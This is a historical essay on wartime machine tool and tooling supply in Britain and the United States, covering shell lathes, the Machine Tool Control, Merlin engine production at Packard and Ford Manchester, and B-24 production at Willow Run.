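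From March 1941 the American Lend-Lease Act let Britain obtain supplies without paying for them at once. The shortage of dollars was no longer an obstacle, but machine tools were just as scarce. The old trading arrangements also survived. The Ministry of Supply told parliament in December 1941 that registered importers distributed the Lend-Lease machine tools, and that most of these importers had been in the business for many years (Hansard, 1941).

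### Shell lathes and the textile-machinery makers

British industry could develop new types of machine tool when the government pressed for them early enough, and shell lathes are the best example. Artillery shells need a great deal of turning, because a press forges the hot steel into only a rough hollow shape and lathes must then cut the outside and inside to size. Other machines cut the screw threads and press on the copper driving band, which grips the grooves of the gun barrel. In 1936 British methods were well behind German ones.

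The War Office began working with a few engineering firms to develop special machines that would replace ordinary lathes. Many of these firms were not making machine tools at the time, and established builders had shown little interest. By 1938 a complete set of machines for making medium shells was on order, and only two of the types in it were adapted directly from ordinary lathes. Complete units were available when war broke out, less than three years after the work began.

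Thirty-eight firms eventually made the twelve main types of machine for medium shells. Nineteen of them, which did not normally make machine tools, supplied well over half of the machines. These firms included general engineers and makers of textile machinery, an industry with spare capacity and some experience of machine tool work. A single-purpose lathe is probably also easier for an outside firm to build than a versatile standard lathe. As a result, Britain made all its own machines for medium shells, even when it was producing more than two million of the shells a month.

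The forging plant improved over the same period. The War Office imported German presses as a stopgap while the steel firm Stewarts & Lloyds developed a new type of plant, which it had running by 1938. The target was 180 forgings an hour, but later plants averaged at least 300. Industry built 42 of the plants in Britain between 1939 and 1942 and sent seven to the United States.

By 1940 British builders had no capacity left for the special lathes that cut the larger 4.5-inch shells, so all of these lathes had to come from Canada. A Canadian engineering firm had studied the War Office's designs before the war and prepared its own versions. Altogether Britain ordered more than 2,000 shell machines from Canada.

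The government used outside firms for gun-making machines as well. Six firms built all the special machines that Britain made for boring, turning and rifling gun barrels. Three of the six were textile-machinery makers, and only one had been a machine tool builder in 1936. They met most of the demand for gun-boring machines and sent some to the United States. However, Britain may have imported at least 30 per cent of its gun-turning lathes from the United States.

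These successes are a slightly misleading guide to what Britain could have done about automatics and other standard production machines. The War Office knew exactly which shells it wanted and could calculate how many machines they required. A maker of automatic lathes had to design for many possible products and compete with American firms that had been improving their models for years. Still, the shell lathes show that, with three years' notice and a definite order, Britain could create a new branch of the industry, largely with firms from outside it.

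### How the industry expanded

In 1939 about 190 British firms worked mainly on machine tools. By early 1942 there were more than 330, and another 310 or so built complete machines as subcontractors. Many of the newcomers were very small. Firms that had made machine tools before the war still produced about three-quarters of peak output. According to the official history of war production, about a third came from general engineering firms. The two figures are compatible because some of those firms were already making a few machine tools in 1939.

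At the end of 1940 the government considered building six new machine tool factories, but it dropped the plan in April 1941 and relied on subcontracting and extensions to existing works. The Ministry of Supply also rented about 5,400 machine tools to machine tool builders by the end of 1944. This was equal to 1.4 per cent of British machine tool output from 1940 to 1944, so the scheme took few machines from arms factories, though the builders also bought some with their own money.

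Workers were harder to find. The industry employed 21,000 people in 1935 and 68,600 in March 1943, when a fifth of them were women. At the end of 1940 women made up only about 4 per cent of the workforce at 250 main firms. Most firms were small and built machines in batches, so they relied heavily on skilled men. In March 1942, after about a year of systematic efforts to train recruits and divide skilled jobs into simpler ones, 62 per cent of the workforce was still skilled.

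The shortage of skilled workers also limited shift work. In September 1940 about half of the 242 major firms ran a second shift, but it was usually small. No more than 30 per cent of the industry's machines ran for more than one shift, compared with 55 to 65 per cent in large munitions factories. Firms often ran a second shift only to make a few parts that had fallen behind. American officials who toured the industry in October 1941 criticised it and thought Britain could ask for fewer American machines if its own machine tool builders made fuller use of their plant.

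They had a point, because a quarter of the firms still had no second shift at the end of 1942, and second shifts may have contributed as little as 10 per cent of total output. But longer hours would have required more skilled workers, and the extra output would have been mainly of types that Britain already made, so it could have replaced only some of the American imports.

### The Machine Tool Control

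From the outbreak of war a government body, the Machine Tool Control, tried to increase the supply of machine tools and decide who should get them. An order of October 1939 let its head, the Controller, give directions to any firm that made, sold or used machine tools. He had great legal power, but for more than a year nobody could tell him how many machines the army, navy and air force programmes needed, let alone how many of each type. The first tentative estimates for 1941 came to about 90,000 machines, costing well over £80 million. Hornby compared the arrival of detailed figures to a "release from working in the dark".

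In the meantime the Control could safely encourage production, because almost every type was short. It promised builders that they would not lose money on unsold machines if they made an agreed number. After the fall of France it also promised to cover builders who raised output above their recent average, without waiting to work out exactly how many machines the country needed. These guarantees served the same purpose as American pool orders, but they were only insurance, and the builder still carried the ordinary risk of profit or loss on sales. In 1942 they covered machines worth more than £10 million, about 30 per cent of the year's output.

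The Control set up an allocation section in June 1940 and a licensing system that December to share out the machines. By 1942 a contractor that wanted a new milling machine applied through the ministry that had given it the work, where officials checked the request against their programme. The Control's engineers then considered whether the machine was the right type and whether the firm could do the job with the machines it already had, perhaps by running them for longer. If they approved, the contractor received a licence to buy from a named manufacturer. In 1942 the Control turned down applications for 8,000 machines.

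When two programmes needed the same scarce machine, officials from the three supply ministries argued the case on the Inter-Service Committee, which the Controller chaired and which usually met at least every ten days. The committee rarely had to send a dispute to ministers. The Ministry of Aircraft Production was the least willing to accept the Control's judgement, and the two quarrelled over the size of the ministry's requirements until April 1942, when the ministry let the Control's experts examine them.

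The Control also tried to get more from machines already in use. It sent teams of engineers to replan production in factories, which sometimes saved large numbers of machines and workers, but there were never enough planning engineers. From September 1941 a corps of about 120 demonstrators travelled round the country in some 40 squads, starting up new machines and training people to run them. The Control also had builders concentrate on fewer models, and by the end of 1943 more than 100 makes of machine tool had gone out of production.

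By the end of 1940 the three supply ministries had received about 66,500 of the 91,000 machines they had needed since the start of the war, or 73 per cent. In 1942 deliveries slightly exceeded the estimated requirement. The Control helped, but American supplies and growing British output probably helped more. The 1942 figures also included many cheap machines for army workshops.

Although the totals improved, some factories were still short of particular machines. In December 1942 the aircraft industry needed 41 large plano-millers, which cut the long spars of bomber wings, for Lancaster production and for two factories that might switch to it. Suppliers could offer at best twelve in nine months and then four a month, so the last would have arrived after more than 16 months. Only one of the two factories could switch because there were too few of these machines.

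### Small tools and gauges

British officials called drills, cutters, jigs, fixtures and gauges "small tools". In 1935 specialist firms sold about £3 million worth, half as much as the machine tool industry sold. By 1943 they sold £42.2 million worth, slightly more than the value of British machine tools and parts. They employed about 54,000 people, more than a third of them women. These figures exclude the small tools that many factories made in their own toolrooms.

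The value of the specialist firms' output, including any rise in prices, doubled in about 27 months between 1940 and 1943. Imports never reached 20 per cent of the total supply. The industry could expand more independently than the machine tool builders, partly because new firms were easier to bring in. About 1,200 firms were selling small tools by 1943, up from fewer than 300 in 1935. The government also spent £8.4 million on plant for making small tools by 1945, about two and a half times what it spent on plant for making machine tools.

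Even so, serious shortages of cutting tools had appeared by the middle of 1940. Milling cutters were scarce for lack of skilled workers and steel, and twist drills for lack of high-speed steel, which stays hard when hot. Taps with accurately ground threads were scarce because there were too few thread-grinding machines to make them.

Some of the shortage came from poor distribution. Firms placed duplicate orders for cheap standard tools, and in 1941 many were building up six months' stock. That autumn, regional committees found that the country had enough standard tools, apart from ground taps, but that they were often in the wrong place. The committees arranged for firms to pass spare tools to neighbours, but could do much less about special tools, which were truly scarce.

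Jigs and fixtures were even harder to standardise, since each was made for one product. Nearly 90 per cent of those sold by specialist firms in 1944 were for aircraft. Aircraft firms made about half of the jigs and fixtures they used, so frequent design changes put a heavy load on their toolrooms as well as on outside suppliers. Unskilled recruits added to the demand because they needed more jigs and fixtures than experienced machinists did.

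Gauges had caused a crisis in the First World War, when factories could make shells faster than they could check them accurately. This time the government approved a dedicated gauge factory in 1937, a second in 1939 and a third soon after war broke out, while the National Physical Laboratory tested and stored the gauges. As a result, there was no serious shortage of manufacturing gauges for ammunition.

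Makers of other gauges had more difficulty, because they lacked precision machine tools such as jig borers, which drill holes in exact positions. At one stage, gauges for checking that engine accessories were interchangeable were so scarce that firms making the same part had to keep passing a single set between them. Britain also depended on America for many of its toolroom instruments. At the end of 1942 it was making about 3,000 micrometers a week, but still needed at least 6,000 a month from the United States in 1943.

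### Torpedoes and Oerlikon guns

Two naval programmes show how much it mattered whether machine tools arrived on time. The torpedo programme kept closely to plan, with at least twelve months' notice for each of its five expansions. These needed more than 4,000 machine tools, mainly lathes, milling machines, drills, grinders and automatics, including some special designs.

The Admiralty divided the work into 36 major schemes, 20 of them for "balancing plant", meaning machines that bring a slow stage of production up to the speed of the rest. For example, if a factory can turn 100 propeller shafts a week but grind only 60, a few more grinders will raise its output by two-thirds without another complete production line. This used scarce machines efficiently, and it was possible because existing torpedo factories already had most of the equipment.

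The Oerlikon was a 20 mm anti-aircraft gun that the navy urgently wanted for warships and merchant ships. In March 1941 the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, told his colleagues that it had fewer than 100 and needed 10,000 to begin with. British factories were making six a month, so 10,000 would have taken them nearly 140 years.

He asked for 40 machine tools a week for ten weeks to complete the existing programme, then 100 a week for another twelve weeks to expand it. This came to 1,600 machines in 22 weeks, twice the average number for each of the five torpedo expansions, in less than half the time. Many were special machines that had to come from the United States. The Ministry of Supply and the Ministry of Aircraft Production wanted the same types for their own 20 mm guns and opposed the navy's claims. American firms making guns for Britain also wanted them.

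The Admiralty had to reduce the expansion scheme, and even then some of the machines had not arrived by the end of 1942. The new manufacturers also needed a lot of tooling. BSA Guns, the gun's parent firm, had broken the work down into simple operations for semi-skilled and unskilled workers, and these operations required 1,000 different jigs and fixtures, not counting any for later design changes.

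Planning explains only part of the difference. The twelve months' notice must have helped the torpedo programme, but the Admiralty also already had experienced torpedo makers, and no other service was competing to build torpedoes. Most Oerlikon production had to start from almost nothing, during the worst of the shortage, with machines that three ministries wanted. An earlier start would have helped, but it would not have removed the competition for American machines.

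The Ministry of Aircraft Production partly got around the problem in 1940. It took over a large share of the American machines intended for making 20 mm guns in France, then reduced its requests for machine tools and asked the United States for more finished guns.

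## The Merlin engine at Packard and at Ford's Manchester factory

By 1940 the Rolls-Royce Merlin already powered the Spitfire and the Hurricane. Two car makers then prepared to build it: Ford's British company, at a new factory in Manchester, and Packard, in Detroit. Although neither had to invent an engine, Ford took about 21 months to get from an agreed site to its first deliveries. Packard took 11 months to get one engine to run for six and a half minutes, and quantity production took longer still.

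### Why engines need so many machine tools

An aero engine is mostly castings and forgings, and machine tools have to cut nearly all of their working surfaces, whereas an airframe is mostly sheet metal that workers form in presses and rivet together in jigs. Each Merlin had twelve cylinders in two banks, so it needed twelve pistons, twelve connecting rods and two cylinder blocks, as well as a crankshaft, a crankcase, and gears to drive the propeller, supercharger, magnetos and pumps.

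The supercharger, which forces extra air into the engine to keep up its power at altitude, illustrates how accurately parts had to be made. *Packard Builds the Rolls-Royce Merlin* (McCutcheon, 2026), a history compiled from US Army records, gives the supercharger's high-gear ratio on one 1940 model as 8.75 to 1. At a crankshaft speed of 3,000 revolutions a minute, the impeller turned at about 26,000, very close to a fixed casing. A small error in the gears, bearings or housing could let the impeller touch the casing.

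Britain therefore put a larger share of its money into plant for engine factories than for airframe factories. According to Hornby's *Factories and Plant* (1958), from 1936 to 1945 the government committed £76.6 million to plant and £33.2 million to buildings for engine factories, and £43.4 million to plant and £64.3 million to buildings for airframe factories. Plant was 70 per cent of the total for engines and 40 per cent for airframes.

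Until 1938, British planners assumed that a car-engine factory could switch to aero engines by replacing certain machines. An investigation that year found that very little of the existing plant would be suitable. The car firms could contribute managers, production engineers and experience of large-scale work, but for most aero engines the government had to give them new factories.

### Packard from 1940 to 1942

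The American government approached two other firms before Packard. In May 1940 the Treasury Secretary, Henry Morgenthau, asked Chrysler about building the Merlin. Chrysler's engineers examined one and concluded within days that designing a new engine would be quicker. Ford's American company then considered an order for 3,000 engines for the United States and 6,000 for Britain. It estimated that tooling up would cost $23 million, on top of $43.5 million for the 3,000 American engines, but admitted these figures were guesses. By 25 June Ford had refused to build for the British, and the deal collapsed. Packard's president had said the day before that his firm would take the work.

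| Date | Progress at Packard |
|---|---|
| 24 June 1940 | President offers to take the contract |
| By 30 July 1940 | Drawings in hand, rules for redrawing them settled |
| September 1940 | Formal agreement to build the engine |
| 1 October 1940 | Army approves plans for 37 production test cells |
| 18 March 1941 | No engine complete, machine tools and gauges short |
| By 21 May 1941 | First engine runs for about 6.5 minutes |
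| 2 August 1941 | Packard demonstrates two engines in public |
| 1942 | Full production begins |

The dates for the agreement, the demonstration and full production come from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Packard V-1650 Merlin*, and the rest comes from McCutcheon.

Packard received the drawings through Ford, which had copied them before it withdrew. Packard marked these prints for preliminary use only and set out to redraw the whole engine. One reason was that British draughtsmen put the view of a part from the left on the right of the front view, while American draughtsmen put it on the left. A machinist who misread the arrangement could make a part the wrong way round. Packard also had to replace British material specifications with American ones, renumber the parts and prepare lists in the form the army required.

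Some of this work was engineering, because the army wanted American generators, pumps and propellers on the engine. Rolls-Royce's representatives, the British Purchasing Commission, the army and Packard all had a say in the changes. Between mid-July and early September 1940, the fuel-pump drive speed rose from 0.60 to 0.74 and then 0.80 of engine speed. Each change required different gears but added little cost, because Packard had not yet made the tooling for them.

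Packard first planned to use British Whitworth screw threads only on highly stressed parts. It later followed British standards for all the engine's fasteners, so that parts would be interchangeable with those made in Britain. The change made work easier for mechanics in the field but harder for the factory, which needed taps, dies and thread gauges in sizes that American shops rarely used.

Starting from nothing also gave Packard an advantage. Rolls-Royce had designed a two-piece cylinder block to cure faults in the one-piece version, and had run twelve engines with it for more than 2,000 hours on the ground and 700 in the air. It had not put the new block into production because it did not want to disrupt its factories in wartime. Packard, which had no Merlin production to disrupt, proposed in August 1940 to tool up for the new block from the start. By 19 September, Rolls-Royce, the British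 Air Ministry and the US Army had accepted the plan.

On 22 August, before Packard had a contract, George Mead, who advised the government on aircraft production, wrote that the firm could start on patterns and dies as soon as the army guaranteed to cover its commitments. A week earlier the Assistant Secretary of War had let aircraft manufacturers buy tooling before they signed contracts, but Packard was apparently still waiting for a letter that applied to the Merlin.

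In March 1941 Packard had no finished engine, and the army blamed a shortage of machine tools and gauges. Later that month army officers listed five things that might delay production: the delivery of machines and tools, the testing of special tools and fixtures, incorrect and out-of-date drawings, design changes from Britain, and the difficulty of building an organisation to make something new. Packard had received 900 design changes in February alone, or about 32 a day. Most were probably small, but someone had to check whether each affected a drawing, a fixture or a gauge.

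By then Packard's machinists had made some parts. In February an army inspector thought some of those for the first engine were poorly made. In May testers had to stop the first engine at only 1,000 revolutions a minute because the vanes of the supercharger impeller were rubbing. By 1 August it had completed a 50-hour endurance test, but metal had torn on the camshaft, the rocker shafts and the connecting-rod bolt holes. That month the army tested another Packard engine and found its altitude performance close to what Rolls-Royce had predicted. Packard had largely succeeded in copying the Merlin but still had to learn to make it in quantity.

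A wartime photograph caption, Detroit Public Library's *Packard engineers checking a Packard Rolls-Royce Merlin XX engine*, dates the start of production to 2 August 1941. According to the series it belongs to, Packard took the Merlin "from blue print to production" in forty weeks, which would put the start of work at 26 October 1940. Packard's president had offered to take the contract four months before that, 58 weeks before the August date, when Packard had a handful of engines on test.

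In March 1941 the army expected Packard to start production either that August at one engine a day or in September at ten a month. It expected output to peak in August 1942 at 40 a day, or 1,000 a month with 25 working days. The army thus allowed about a year for the build-up, roughly as long as Packard had taken to get its first engine running. Packard eventually built 54,714 Merlins for the US Army Air Forces, and Continental Motors built another 797.

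### Ford's factory in Manchester

When war broke out, the British government considered asking Ford to build Merlins as a shadow firm. By January 1940 it had settled on a site at Trafford Park in Manchester, with more than £4 million for machine tools. Ford delivered its first engines in October 1941. The factory eventually employed more than 16,000 people and built over 29,000 Merlins.

The table gives average monthly deliveries of Rolls-Royce engines, from Hornby's figures. Rolls-Royce managed the Glasgow factory as well as its established works at Derby and Crewe.

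| Quarter | Ford, Manchester | Rolls-Royce, Glasgow | Rolls-Royce, Derby and Crewe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1941 | 0 | 20 | 732 |
| First, 1942 | 143 | 396 | 946 |
| First, 1943 | 524 | 524 | 993 |
| First, 1944 | 793 | 574 | 1,027 |
| Third, 1944 | 900 | 543 | 944 |

Ford's output grew 3.66-fold between early 1942 and early 1943, and by 51 per cent in the next year. The original plan was for just over 400 engines a month on two shifts, and Ford passed this within about 17 months of its first deliveries. In 1943 the government raised the target to 1,000 a month, which Ford had still not quite reached in the summer of 1944.

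Rolls-Royce's Glasgow factory is a useful comparison because Rolls-Royce designed the Merlin. The government approved the factory in May 1939, and about 20 to 22 months later, in early 1941, it was delivering about 20 engines a month. Ford took almost the same time, 21 months from site to first deliveries. Ford's unfamiliarity with the engine therefore does not seem to have delayed it much overall. Both factories needed buildings and machine tools, and Ford's engineers could study and redraw the engine while they waited.

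Ford also had an easier product to make once it started, because it built only three versions of the Merlin, all substantially the same, while Glasgow built fourteen. Hornby thought no other major engine factory had this advantage. Elsewhere, managers built up output and then had to cut it drastically to introduce a new type. A new version could also require new machine tools, and by the end of the war some engine factories had received three times the money originally allotted to them for plant.

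### Redrawing for interchangeable parts

The usual explanation of what the car firms added is a story from the memoirs of Stanley Hooker, a Rolls-Royce engineer, retold in a post in the online discussion *Spitfire/Hurricane etc and drop tanks*. Ford's engineers said that they could not build the Merlin from Rolls-Royce's drawings. Someone at Rolls-Royce supposed that the tolerances, the permitted errors in each dimension, were too tight for a car maker. Ford replied that they were much too loose and redrew the engine, which Hooker said took about a year.

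To illustrate the effect of tolerances with invented figures, suppose the drawings allow a shaft to measure between 0.998 and 1.002 inches, and its hole between 1.001 and 1.005. The largest shaft will not fit the smallest hole, and the smallest shaft will be loose in the largest hole. A skilled fitter can choose matching pairs or correct a part by hand. If the factory instead keeps the shafts between 0.999 and 1.001 inches and the holes between 1.002 and 1.004, any shaft will fit any hole, with a gap of 0.001 to 0.005 inch. The new parts are also within the old limits, so they can go into older engines.

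Hooker's account is plausible for Ford, because a factory that planned to build hundreds of engines a month with many new workers could not rely on much hand fitting. But he wrote decades after the event, and the exchange reads like a story he had told many times. His account also does not establish how many dimensions Ford changed, or by how much.

People sometimes tell the same story about Packard, but the evidence there is weaker. The drafting rules that Packard sent to the army in July 1940 covered the arrangement of views, numbering, materials, threads and how to write tolerances. They did not include a general order to tighten tolerances. That September, Packard and the army discussed a dimension on one accessory drawing. The army wanted to write it as 0.265 inch, plus up to 0.020, while Packard usually allowed 0.010 either way. Both methods permit a total variation of 0.020 inch, so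 they differed only in notation. Packard's engineers may have tightened other dimensions, but most of the known reasons for redrawing were unrelated to poor British accuracy.

Writers on the Merlin still disagree about how much hand fitting Rolls-Royce did, perhaps partly because they are describing different dates. In the late 1930s Derby was a fairly small works building an engine that changed often, so its methods then are a poor guide to those of the large wartime factories. An article from Aircraft Production, reproduced by the Aircraft Engine Historical Society, describes Merlin production at a factory under Rolls-Royce's direct control. According to the article, the design had changed little for several years, which had let the engineers develop tooling far ahead of the aircraft industry's usual standard. The magazine published the article by arrangement with the Ministry of Aircraft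 Production, so it may flatter the factory, but it conflicts with the idea that only car makers knew how to mass-produce the engine.

Output per worker does not settle the argument either. Ford reached 900 engines a month with about 16,000 workers, while Glasgow's best month was 763 with more than 20,000. But Glasgow made many more versions and bought in less from subcontractors. Its foundry supplied Ford as well as Rolls-Royce, and Austin also did work for Ford, so Ford's workforce figure leaves out some of the labour that went into its engines.

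Packard's redrawing took about as long as Ford's. It began around the end of July 1940, and according to Detroit Public Library's *Men working at drafting tables for production of Packard Rolls-Royce Merlin XX*, draughtsmen worked through the winter and continued in a new building in late spring. The first engine was ready to run by then, so they must have drawn most of the parts much earlier and spent the later months on changes, corrections and tooling.

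### Where the time went

The time each kind of work took can be estimated roughly, but the estimates cannot simply be added together because much of the work overlapped.

| Work | Packard | British engine factories |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing and planning | About ten months, from July 1940 to late spring 1941 | About a year at Ford, by Hooker's recollection |
| Waiting for machine tools | Still short six months after the September 1940 agreement | Usually two or three months longer than planned |
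| Making tooling | From late August 1940 at the earliest, with special tools still a concern in March 1941 | Within the 21 months before Ford's first deliveries |
| Training and building up output | Began before August 1941, with peak output forecast a year later | Usually about 15 months from first deliveries to planned output |

Hornby found that machine tools caused by far the greatest difficulty at the new engine factories, but that special efforts in Britain and America usually kept the delay to two or three months. This British figure can be misleading because it measures delay against a schedule that already allowed for a long wait. If a firm expected its machines in 15 months and got them in 18, the delay would be only three months of an 18-month wait.

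A shortage of machine tools and gauges was probably the main limit on production at Packard by March 1941, since the army gave it as the reason that no engine had been finished. It may not have been the main limit earlier. A toolmaker cannot make a gauge until a draughtsman has fixed the dimension, and the 900 changes in February must have sent some finished tooling back for correction. Unsettled drawings could therefore have caused the shortage of gauges.

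A long wait is unsurprising for a plant of this size. One Packard factory held more than 3,000 machines that had cost over $18 million, according to another Detroit Public Library caption. Floor space was easier to find. Packard planned for more than a million square feet and got almost half of it by rearranging its existing plants, according to the library's plan of the factory.

Packard began training before the factory was complete. As each part of the machining division became ready, apprentices joined experienced workers there, and they built up a stock of parts some weeks before production began (Detroit Public Library). Starting early kept the initial training from delaying production, but some learning still had to wait, because some faults appeared only when workers assembled and ran the engine.

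Even American-made accessories needed development. British spark plugs cost about $5 each, and the army hoped to replace them with American ones at $1. Manufacturers tried several designs on test engines, where some failed or wore too quickly. The army did not recommend a plug for preliminary production until 17 October 1941, 15 months after the work began. The delay did not hold up the first engines, because Packard could build and test them with other plugs.

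This work changed some officers' view of copying foreign engines. In April 1941 Captain C. S. Irvine, an army inspector who followed the Packard project closely, recommended that the United States put no more of them into quantity production if it had an experimental American engine of similar power. Chrysler had reached a similar conclusion before the work started. Both were probably wrong about the Merlin, since a new engine would have needed the same machine tools and tooling, plus years of development to become as reliable.

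### Other engines under licence

Like Packard, the British car firms that built Bristol engines needed one to two years to begin making an existing design. Under a 1936 programme, five of them joined Bristol in a shadow group, which delivered its first engine by November 1937. Four firms made different parts, and Austin and Bristol assembled the engines. The arrangement depended on parts from separate factories fitting together, and it was already working two years before Ford took on the Merlin. By the end of the war, shadow firms had built more than 67,000 Bristol engines, twice as many as Bristol itself.

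The time and plant required depended a good deal on the engine. The Armstrong Siddeley Cheetah, which powered training aircraft, was simple enough to make in a car factory with some extra machines to balance the line. Rover joined as a shadow firm in 1939 and later supplied a third of the engines. Total output rose from under 200 a month in 1939 to 720 in October 1942, with no new factory and little building work.

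Production of Napier's Sabre engine went badly even though its designer managed the new factory. The Air Ministry chose a site near Liverpool, far from Napier's works in London and against the firm's wishes. It also insisted on a large proportion of general-purpose machines so that the factory could change to another engine later. Deliveries did not start until 1942, and each Sabre took far more labour than any other British engine. The general-purpose machines were a sensible precaution, but they required more skilled workers, who were already scarce.

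At the larger British engine factories, production usually began within two years of agreement on a site and reached the planned rate in just under three. Packard was quick by this standard. It demonstrated engines 13 months after accepting the work, perhaps because it could use existing buildings and was close to suppliers and toolmakers in Detroit. It was forecast to reach peak production 26 months after the president's offer, which was also faster than the British average.

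### Engines as a limit on aircraft output

Ford's best rate of 900 Merlins a month would have equipped 900 single-engined Hurricanes or 225 four-engined Lancasters, without any spares. In early 1944 Ford was making about one in seven of the aircraft engines built in Britain, so a serious stoppage in Manchester would soon have affected several aircraft factories.

American officials expected the supply of engines to limit aircraft production before anything else did. After war broke out in Europe, the Army Air Corps planned for 40,000 planes a year and calculated that it would need more than 82,000 engines, about two for each plane. In May 1940 General George Brett told aircraft manufacturers that engines threatened to be the main bottleneck, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*.

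Much of the early expansion therefore went into engines. Between September 1939 and July 1940, the American aircraft industry spent over $34 million on engine and propeller plants and $13 million on airframe plants. Floor space in engine factories grew 3.7-fold between January 1939 and January 1941, compared with 2.4-fold in airframe factories. British and French orders paid for a large part of this expansion and roughly quadrupled American engine capacity, mostly before the US government's own programme began in June 1940.

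In 1940 officials feared a shortage of engines more than any other limit on production, but it is hard to say how many aircraft were late because they lacked engines. In March 1941 army officers did not expect Packard's delays to increase the need for the Allison, the main American engine of the same kind, unless the delays became much longer. The early expansion may have prevented some of the shortage that Brett had predicted.

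Aircraft builders could not easily make up for a shortage of one engine by fitting another. In June 1940 officials in Washington wanted to put Merlins in 1,258 fighters designed for the Allison. Colonel Oliver Echols, a senior officer in army aircraft procurement, objected that his engineers did not have installation drawings and that the change would take months. The Merlin also needed a different cooling system, which used a mixture of water and glycol under pressure. Three months later, Curtiss still lacked basic information about where the engine's mounts, pipes and controls would go.

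Engine factories could also limit the quality of aircraft. In May 1941 Curtiss asked for a Merlin with a two-stage supercharger, which would give one of its experimental fighters much better performance at high altitude. The army replied on 1 July that Packard could not feasibly develop one at that time. A Rolls-Royce representative had already warned that the work must not interfere with the existing contract. Packard still designed a version that autumn and was building two-stage Merlins by 1943. The new engine raised the Mustang fighter's ceiling by more than two miles, according to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society.

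## The B-24 bomber at Willow Run

In January 1941 the Ford Motor Company offered to build the B-24 Liberator, a four-engined American bomber, at a rate of one an hour. Its new factory at Willow Run in Michigan finished its first B-24 in September 1942 and reached roughly the promised rate in March 1944. Ford was using part of the building about six months after breaking ground. Until the autumn of 1942, tooling was probably the main cause of delay in producing the bombers.

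### Dies and jigs for one aircraft

Because an airframe is mostly sheet metal, Willow Run depended less than the Merlin factories on machines that cut metal and more on presses, dies and assembly jigs. Workers could use presses and riveting guns to build many kinds of aircraft, but the dies and jigs fit only one.

This made the shortage harder for officials to relieve. In 1941 they could divert a lathe from a car maker to an arms factory, but not a die for a B-24 wing rib, because someone had to design it and a toolmaker then had to cut, fit and test it. Toolmakers took years to train, and engine factories, gauge makers and machine tool builders also needed them.

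Trainor's *How Ford's Willow Run Assembly Plant Helped Win World War II* puts Ford's tool design group at about 1,000 people, who worked round the clock for almost a year. Their work led to 11,000 fixtures, some of them 60 feet tall, and 1,600 specially designed machine tools. Sherman and Shackman's *Willow Run's Glory Days* puts the group at 900 and also reports more than 30,000 stamping dies, equal to eight or nine car model changes. Both articles appeared at least fifty years after the events, and neither cites a Ford or Air Force record for its counts, so the figures indicate only the rough size of the job.

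If these figures are about right, each designer was responsible for 41 to 46 dies and fixtures in the year, or one every eight or nine days. A car maker that changed its model every year would have spread the same die work over eight or nine years. The total was at least twice the 10,000 to 20,000 tools Mensforth thought a new British aircraft needed. The B-24 was a big aircraft, and Ford presumably made dies for many parts that other builders would have formed by hand or with a rubber pad.

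Counts of the bomber's parts range from 450,000 in Trainor's article to 1,225,000 in Sherman and Shackman's. The number of different parts matters more for tooling, because one set of dies can make every copy of a part. Trainor gives about 30,000 separate components.

### From San Diego to the first bomber

Consolidated Aircraft of San Diego had designed the B-24 and was building it in small numbers. In the autumn of 1940 the Army Air Corps planned a production pool in which Ford would make 100 "knock-down" sets of parts a month and new plants at Fort Worth and Tulsa would assemble them (History of War, *Liberator Production Pool*). In December the government asked Ford to build 1,200 B-24s, according to Weber's *A Historical Perspective* (2001).

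Edsel Ford, the company's president, and Charles Sorensen, its head of production, visited San Diego the next month. According to Sorensen's account, taken from his memoirs and published on the website of the consulting firm Strategos, Consolidated was assembling bombers outdoors on a steel fixture that changed shape with the temperature, so no two aircraft came out alike without further adjustment. He concluded that uniform wing sections from Ford would not fit aircraft built this way.

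Thermal expansion was a real problem for large steel fixtures. Steel expands by about 6.5 millionths of its length for each degree Fahrenheit, so a 50-foot fixture that warms by 30 degrees between morning and afternoon grows by about 0.12 inch (600 inches × 30 × 0.0000065). The optical instruments that British firms used on their jigs could detect an error less than a tenth as large over that distance.

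Sorensen spent the night working out how to divide the bomber into large units, build each on its own line and bring them together for final assembly. By four in the morning he had sketched a factory a mile long. Consolidated's president offered Ford an order for 1,000 sets of wings, but Sorensen insisted on building the whole aircraft, which required far more dies and jigs than wings alone would have.

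| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| January 1941 | Ford's executives visit San Diego |
| 21 February 1941 | Air Corps issues letters of intent to Ford |
| 18 April 1941 | Ford breaks ground at Willow Run |
| September to November 1941 | Plant begins making parts |
| June 1942 | Employment reaches 22,435, with no bomber complete |
| 10 September 1942 | Plant completes its first B-24 |
| Whole of 1942 | Output of 56 |
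| January 1943 | Output of 31 |
| June 1943 | Output of 190, employment peaks at 42,506 |
| March 1944 | Output of 453 |
| 28 June 1945 | Production ends |

The monthly and yearly output figures come from Sherman and Shackman. The exact dates and the employment figures come from the *Chronology* in *Planning the Home Front*, a book about the plant and housing for its workers. Accounts differ on when Ford began making parts and on the month in which the plant built 453 bombers. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, an online exhibit by the museum that Henry Ford founded, gives April 1944 for the 453 bombers, while Sherman and Shackman and the *Chronology* give March.

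Ford completed its first bomber about 20 months after the San Diego visit. Its British company took a similar time, 21 months, to go from an agreed site to its first Merlin engines. Bomber output took another 18 months to peak. It grew sixfold between January and June 1943, doubling about every two months, but the next doubling took about seven months.

Consolidated's drawings delayed the start of toolmaking. Trainor describes teams of 70 engineers and draughtsmen travelling between Michigan and San Diego for six months. They found the drawings incomplete and inconsistent, and only the foremen knew some of the missing information. Ford had two B-24s flown to Dearborn, where its staff took them apart piece by piece. It eventually turned about 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000, which workers new to aircraft could follow more easily.

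Ford's engineers also changed some parts to suit their methods. Consolidated made a landing gear pivot from about half a dozen pieces of steel, along with tubes and plates. It had nearly 100 welds, and inspectors had to X-ray each one. Ford replaced this with three large castings, according to Sherman and Shackman. Such changes took engineers' time in 1941 but saved skilled labour on every later bomber.

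The layout work continued well after the plant opened. The Henry Ford's photograph *Draftsmen Working in the Lofting Division for B-24 Assembly* is dated 6 October 1942, nearly four weeks after the first bomber. It shows draughtsmen with full-size layouts of the fuselage and wing, which toolmakers would use to shape dies and jigs. The draughtsmen may have been correcting old layouts or drawing new versions.

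In May 1942, *Ford Bomber Plant* (Greymouth Evening Star, 1942) reported that Ford had cut one operation on a wing section from 41 hours to 30 minutes, and that the plant might reach peak production by the end of the year. The saving may well have been genuine, but it could not speed up production of the whole aircraft by the same factor, because a bomber also needed all its other parts. The plant had not finished any bombers by that May.

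### Hard dies or soft dies

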